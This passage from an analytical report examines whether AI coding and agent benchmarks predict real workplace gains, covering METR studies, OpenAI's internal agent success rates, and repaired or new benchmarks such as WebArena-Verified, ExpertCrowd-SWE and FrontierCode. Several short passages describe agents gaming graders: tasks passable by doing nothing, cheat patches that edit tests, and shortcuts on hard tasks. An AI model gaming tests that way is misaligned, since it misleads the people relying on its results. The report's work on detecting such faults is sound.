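These are real tasks, which makes the figures more relevant to work than most benchmark scores. But the design gives little evidence of why success doubled. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even with no improvement in the agents, the overall rate would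 rise from 52% to 68% if researchers went from assigning equal numbers of both to assigning four monitoring tasks for every coding task.

In an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI explains that an AI agent classified whether tasks had succeeded, and that the results left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method before November and has not released the underlying records. The September post also says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

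This also means that a task not counted as a success did not necessarily fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% success rate as agents failing three-quarters of such coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

In another OpenAI project, agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations into slowdowns in ChatGPT over about three months, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause* (2026). They found the cause in more than 600 cases and proposed a fix in about 400. Engineers released about 50 fixes that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion, and about 15 were exactly what the agent had written. Few proposed fixes were therefore released unchanged, but a success rate of 15 in 400 would understate how well the agents did, since finding the cause is often the hard part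 and engineers may still be working on other fixes.

### Do benchmark gains predict gains at work?

A proper test would randomly assign different models to similar workers and check whether the models with higher benchmark scores led to better results. None of these studies did that, so they offer only indirect evidence.

Benchmark scores and workplace results mostly moved in the same direction. Between early 2025 and late 2026, benchmark scores rose, METR's evidence shifted from a slowdown towards a probable speed-up, and OpenAI's agents finished more tasks alone. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, each newer generation of tools had a larger cumulative effect. But many other things also changed, including the tools built around the models and people's skill in using them.

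The size of a benchmark score is a much poorer guide to workplace results. In METR's first trial, experienced developers were slower with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own. METR says its maintainer study makes that result slightly less surprising, since much of the code that passed the tests would have needed more work.

He and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI gained more than those who did not after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no clear extra gain. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks. By the last release, only 36 developers were working without AI, so the comparison was imprecise, and the records do not show which model anyone used. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified also rose by only 6 points between August 2025 and February 2026, so the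 benchmark did not imply a large change.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons more directly. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap must come from the tasks, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a grader, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on earlier conversations. OpenAI's figures also count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without help. The ratios therefore don't measure the error in any particular benchmark, but they are a reason not to treat a benchmark's time horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over.

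### A patch, a merged change and a release

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears once it is clear what each one counted.

| Evidence | What it counts | Main result | Basis for claims about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, maintainer review | Agents' first attempts that a maintainer would accept | 24 points below the test score, after adjustment | Same changes under two standards, so it isolates the choice of grader |
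| METR, first trial | Time to finish a task | 19% longer with AI | Random assignment |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | About doubled, with 1.5 times linked to each person's AI use | Before and after, compared with colleagues |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits, projects and releases | Up 180%, 50% and 30% | Before and after, compared with similar developers |
| OpenAI | Research tasks finished without help | 23% in March, 46% in October | No comparison group |

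The maintainers in METR's study accepted about 23% of the agents' attempts before adjustment. The company that He and colleagues studied merged about 85% of its pull requests, and by the end of the study it was labelling most of them as AI-authored. These figures are compatible because a developer at the company chose the task, could correct the agent's work before submitting it and could revise it after a review, while METR's agents had none of this help.

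A programmer who supervises three agents may also take longer over each task and still finish more in a month. The two findings agree that AI helped least with older code. METR's first trial took place on mature projects. When the company's developers used AI, output rose by 44% in code from 2022 onwards, but by only 12% in older code, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

Two studies that counted pull requests got fairly similar results. Demirer and colleagues found a 65% rise in pull requests from interactive agents, or 1.65 times the earlier number, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2.1 times that He and colleagues give for their company. He and colleagues did not count releases, so their study doesn't show whether releases at the company rose as little as they did on GitHub.

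The studies conflict more seriously about quality. METR's maintainers found functional faults in code that had passed the tests, while He and colleagues saw no rise in the share of changes later undone. Developers may have caught the faults before merging, or they may have missed them because people at the company were reading less of the code. To settle this, researchers would need to follow the same changes for a year or more and count the defects users encounter.

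Lighter review also makes merging a less stable measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. FrontierCode already grades agents by whether a maintainer would merge their work. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code, in which case acceptance rates from 2024 and 2026 would not measure the same thing.

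## Repaired and replacement benchmarks

Benchmark developers have responded to these problems by repairing old benchmarks and writing new ones. The most useful evidence that either approach works would be the new grader's error rate, meaning how often it passes bad work or fails good work. Developers more often publish new scores, which can fall or spread out for reasons unrelated to better grading.

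### WebArena-Verified

WebArena's original graders could reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a wrong one that contained the right words. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) kept the copied websites but reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the graders.

The agent now has to report, in a fixed format, what kind of work it did (finding information, changing something or reaching a page), whether it succeeded, and what data it found. The business-software company ServiceNow maintains the benchmark. Its guide, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of counting a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. One agent labels the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The grader treats these as months, converts them to the same form as the reference answer and then compares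 the counts. This type-aware comparison needs no language model.

The grader also reads a log of the browser's requests to the website, which shows the pages the agent opened and the changes it made. In one of ServiceNow's examples, an agent has to retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader passed this run because it checked only the page. The new grader fails it because the agent did not report retrieving anything.

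Researchers can regrade saved logs without rerunning the websites, so they can apply later grader corrections to old runs. Each result includes codes that identify the exact grader and task set, which should prevent unannounced changes like those Liu found in τ²-bench.

El hattami and colleagues report that the repairs reduced false negatives by "approximately 11%" for one agent. Their abstract does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. If the old grader wrongly rejected 100 of the 812 runs, a relative cut of 11% would leave 89 of those errors, while a cut of 11 percentage points across all tasks would leave about 11. The second reading fits better with a review of every task. The abstract also gives no figure for false positives, so the main argument for the new grader is its design.

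The size of the smaller "Hard" set has changed too. The abstract describes a 137-task set that cuts the cost of testing by 83%, which is the share of tasks left out. The released version has 258 tasks, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). By the same calculation, it would cut the cost by 68%, or less if hard tasks take longer.

### The CVE-Bench repair

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to it during its development and reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction.

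The CVE-Bench result is clearer than WebArena-Verified's, but some of the researchers who wrote the checklist had also built CVE-Bench and were still developing it. The result shows that the checklist can catch a serious fault before release. A benchmark that many people have already examined would probably gain less from it.

Some of the checklist's advice takes little effort to follow. It recommends giving each task an automatic solver, to prove the task is possible, and looking into odd patterns in early tests. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if they pass only the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

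### ExpertCrowd-SWE

After its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Toptal, a supplier of freelance experts, built this way. Seventeen engineers wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. Each task requires an unpublished change to a project the engineer knows well. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

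Agents work offline and cannot see later versions of the code. Toptal has published 24 tasks and keeps the other 76 private. The researchers also compared every task with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

Each task has its own list of weighted criteria, usually about ten, and an agent earns partial credit for meeting some of them. Two kinds of rule can reduce this credit:

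- A **blocker** is an essential criterion. If the agent fails it, the score cannot rise above a fixed limit, such as 0.60.
- A **gate** is a condition such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. If the agent breaks it, the score is zero. Only 14 tasks have gates.

For example, an agent that meets criteria worth 80% of the total would normally score 0.80. If one of the unmet criteria was a blocker with a limit of 0.60, the agent would score 0.60. If it had also broken a gate, it would score 0.

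The developers test each grader before using it. The reference solution must score exactly 1, while the untouched code and a version with only an added comment must score 0. This check would have caught the τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. It does not test whether the grader accepts correct solutions that differ from the reference. Overly narrow tests, which reject such solutions, were the most common fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

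To test the graders, some task writers also supplied control patches, which are code changes whose correct grade is already known. In 35 tasks, the grader must accept a different valid solution. In 30, it must reject a cheat, such as a change that edits the tests, and in 42 it must give a lazy attempt a low score. Sixty-five tasks have no alternative solution to show whether the grader is too strict. A senior engineer reviewed every task, but the paper gives no error rate for the graders. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit.

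They ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
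| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% includes partial credit, and the model earned full credit in only about a quarter of its runs. Its lead over Astra is not statistically significant, since a task-by-task comparison gives a 95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 9.7 points ahead. Astra was more consistent and used a median of 33 steps per run, compared with 160 for Opus 5.5.

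The researchers may also have affected this comparison by discarding and repeating any run that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened to 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. If 27 of Opus 5.5's 500 scored runs had counted as zero instead of its average score, it would have scored about 63.7%, the same as Astra. The real effect was probably smaller, because agents are more likely to reach a limit on hard tasks, where they would have scored below average.

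### What choosing hard tasks does to a ranking

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current leading models. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it can be unfair to the models used in the selection. Suppose two equally good agents each solve a random half of 200 tasks, and the developers keep only the 100 that the first agent failed. On those tasks, the first agent would score 0% and the second about 50%.

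The bias in ExpertCrowd-SWE must be much weaker, but readers cannot tell from the paper how large it is or which models it favours. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task five times during the benchmark's construction, and the paper does not specify which models' results decided the final selection. If Opus 5's failures counted most, the selection may have lowered the scores of similar models, such as Opus 5.5. The paper does not list this problem among its limitations.

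Removing easy tasks also widens the gaps between agents. Opus 5.5 leads Grok 4.6 by 35 points on these tasks. If the benchmark had another 100 tasks that both always completed, they would score about 84% and 66%, and the lead would shrink to 18 points with the ranking unchanged. A wide spread helps tell agents apart, but it doesn't show how much they would differ on ordinary work.

### FrontierCode 2.0

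METR found that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes SWE-bench's tests. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, developed FrontierCode to grade code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and listed what they would require before merging a change.

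FrontierCode also calls its essential requirements blockers, but it penalizes failing them more harshly than ExpertCrowd-SWE does. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all earns a weighted share of the remaining points for qualities such as readability.

The grader runs ordinary tests and limits which files the agent may change and by how much. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the problem. A language model judges style. In some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the agent's code, so a correct change does not fail because of an unexpected function name.

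One task shows how strict the maintainers can be. The agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could send the first line of a warning to a different place from the rest. A maintainer could reasonably insist on this, but a user who only wanted working warnings might accept the code.

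Each task's author tested the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a valid one that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it once as a lower false positive rate and elsewhere as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. They compared FrontierCode with SWE-bench Pro as it was before Scale AI's repairs. They do not report having maintainers review agents' changes without the criteria, which would most directly test whether the grades match decisions to merge.

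Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, so copying that change is less likely to earn full marks. New "thoroughness" criteria cover things an agent should infer from the code. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the program, the agent should fix both.

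These criteria resemble the tests for unrequested behaviour that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a competent engineer would have known to do the extra work. Experienced reviewers can disagree about this, and outsiders cannot check Cognition's decisions because the tasks are private.

Cognition published scores for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
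|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

### Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents requests written like messages from a colleague. Its website compares one of these requests with SWE-bench Pro's Google Books task. The SWE-bench Pro instructions have 6,008 characters and name about 39 functions, files and other pieces of code, while Snorkel's example has 639 characters and names none.

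Fixed tests work badly with such short requests because the agent has to choose its own names and structure. Snorkel therefore has a second agent, following instructions from experts, read each solution and write tests to fit it. This should reduce false negatives, but two solutions to the same task may be given different tests, so a difference between two agents' scores could come partly from the testing agent.

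A task counts as solved only if the change passes both the fixed and the adapted tests and reaches minimum scores for quality. The quality scores cover a list of criteria, unnecessary code, the project's usual practices and "taste". Claude Opus 4.8 led a July 2026 version of the leaderboard with 24.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%.

An agent can score low on this measure even when most of its code works. If a change had an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. The thresholds are also a matter of choice, and a slightly more lenient one could raise the scores considerably.

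### The builders' interests

All three new coding benchmarks come from companies that sell related products or services. Toptal supplies experts like those who wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE, Snorkel sells data for training and testing AI, and Cognition sells products that compete with some of those it ranks.

Cognition also makes the model SWE-2. In September 2026, it promoted the model in *Introducing SWE-2* with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1 and at a much lower cost. SWE-2 ranks third of the eight models in the table on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Cognition might have tuned the model to version 1.1, perhaps unintentionally, but that is not the only plausible explanation, because SWE-2 also scored close to Astra on DeepSWE, which another company makes. Cognition published the lower score, which is some evidence that it did not design version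 2.0 to favour its own model.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an alternative to a percentage score. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. Unlike a percentage score, which also depends on how many easy tasks a benchmark contains, a time horizon has no upper limit, although measuring a longer one requires longer tasks.

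METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

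A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

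*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

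On November 20, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

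METR also asked models to do more open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks like those in METR's main set, which are mostly well-specified software problems whose results a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish the same work much faster.

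The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could lengthen or shorten each horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

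Equal proportional increases in time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

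### Secrecy, quality and renewal

Keeping tasks private makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Private tasks are also not completely secret, because a tester has to send them to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. METR therefore uses outside providers of open models only if they agree not to keep the data. Publishing some tasks, as Toptal does, is a reasonable compromise. Readers can examine the 24 public tasks, and if agents' scores later rise faster on those than on the private ones, that would suggest leakage.

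Grading for quality measures more of what maintainers care about, but it takes more work and introduces disagreement. The 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 would have taken at least 5,280 hours at 40 hours per task, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. METR's study showed that even careful maintainers disagree. ExpertCrowd-SWE limits the problem by giving language-model judges less than 1% of the total weight, but its grader measures less of the code's style as a result.

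Updating a benchmark often keeps its tasks hard and removes leaked ones, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. FrontierCode went from version 1.0 to 2.0 in less than five months. Opus 5.5's score fell by 9 points between versions 1.1 and 2.0, and SWE-2's fell by 26. Someone who saw only the scores might think the models had become worse.

Developers can reduce this problem by running the same models on both versions, as Cognition did. This becomes harder as models are retired. When METR (2026) expanded its tasks in January, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds.

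### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both old and new benchmarks. The trail would include the hidden requirements, the second score on cleaner tasks, and a description of how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed, what they had done to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remained.

Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic made a similar disclosure for Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies still reported the scores. Such a note does not help a buyer much unless it also gives the score without the suspect tasks.

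Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the tasks or how it had checked them. Cursor also promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench, and nobody outside the two companies can verify these results.

A full audit trail could conflict with keeping tasks private, because a list of hidden requirements would reveal part of the answers. Developers could instead publish the number and type of faults found and let independent reviewers inspect the tasks in confidence. ExpertCrowd-SWE already discloses its control patches, discarded runs and confidence intervals. An independently measured error rate for its graders would also be valuable, and one is even more necessary for FrontierCode because all of its tasks are private.
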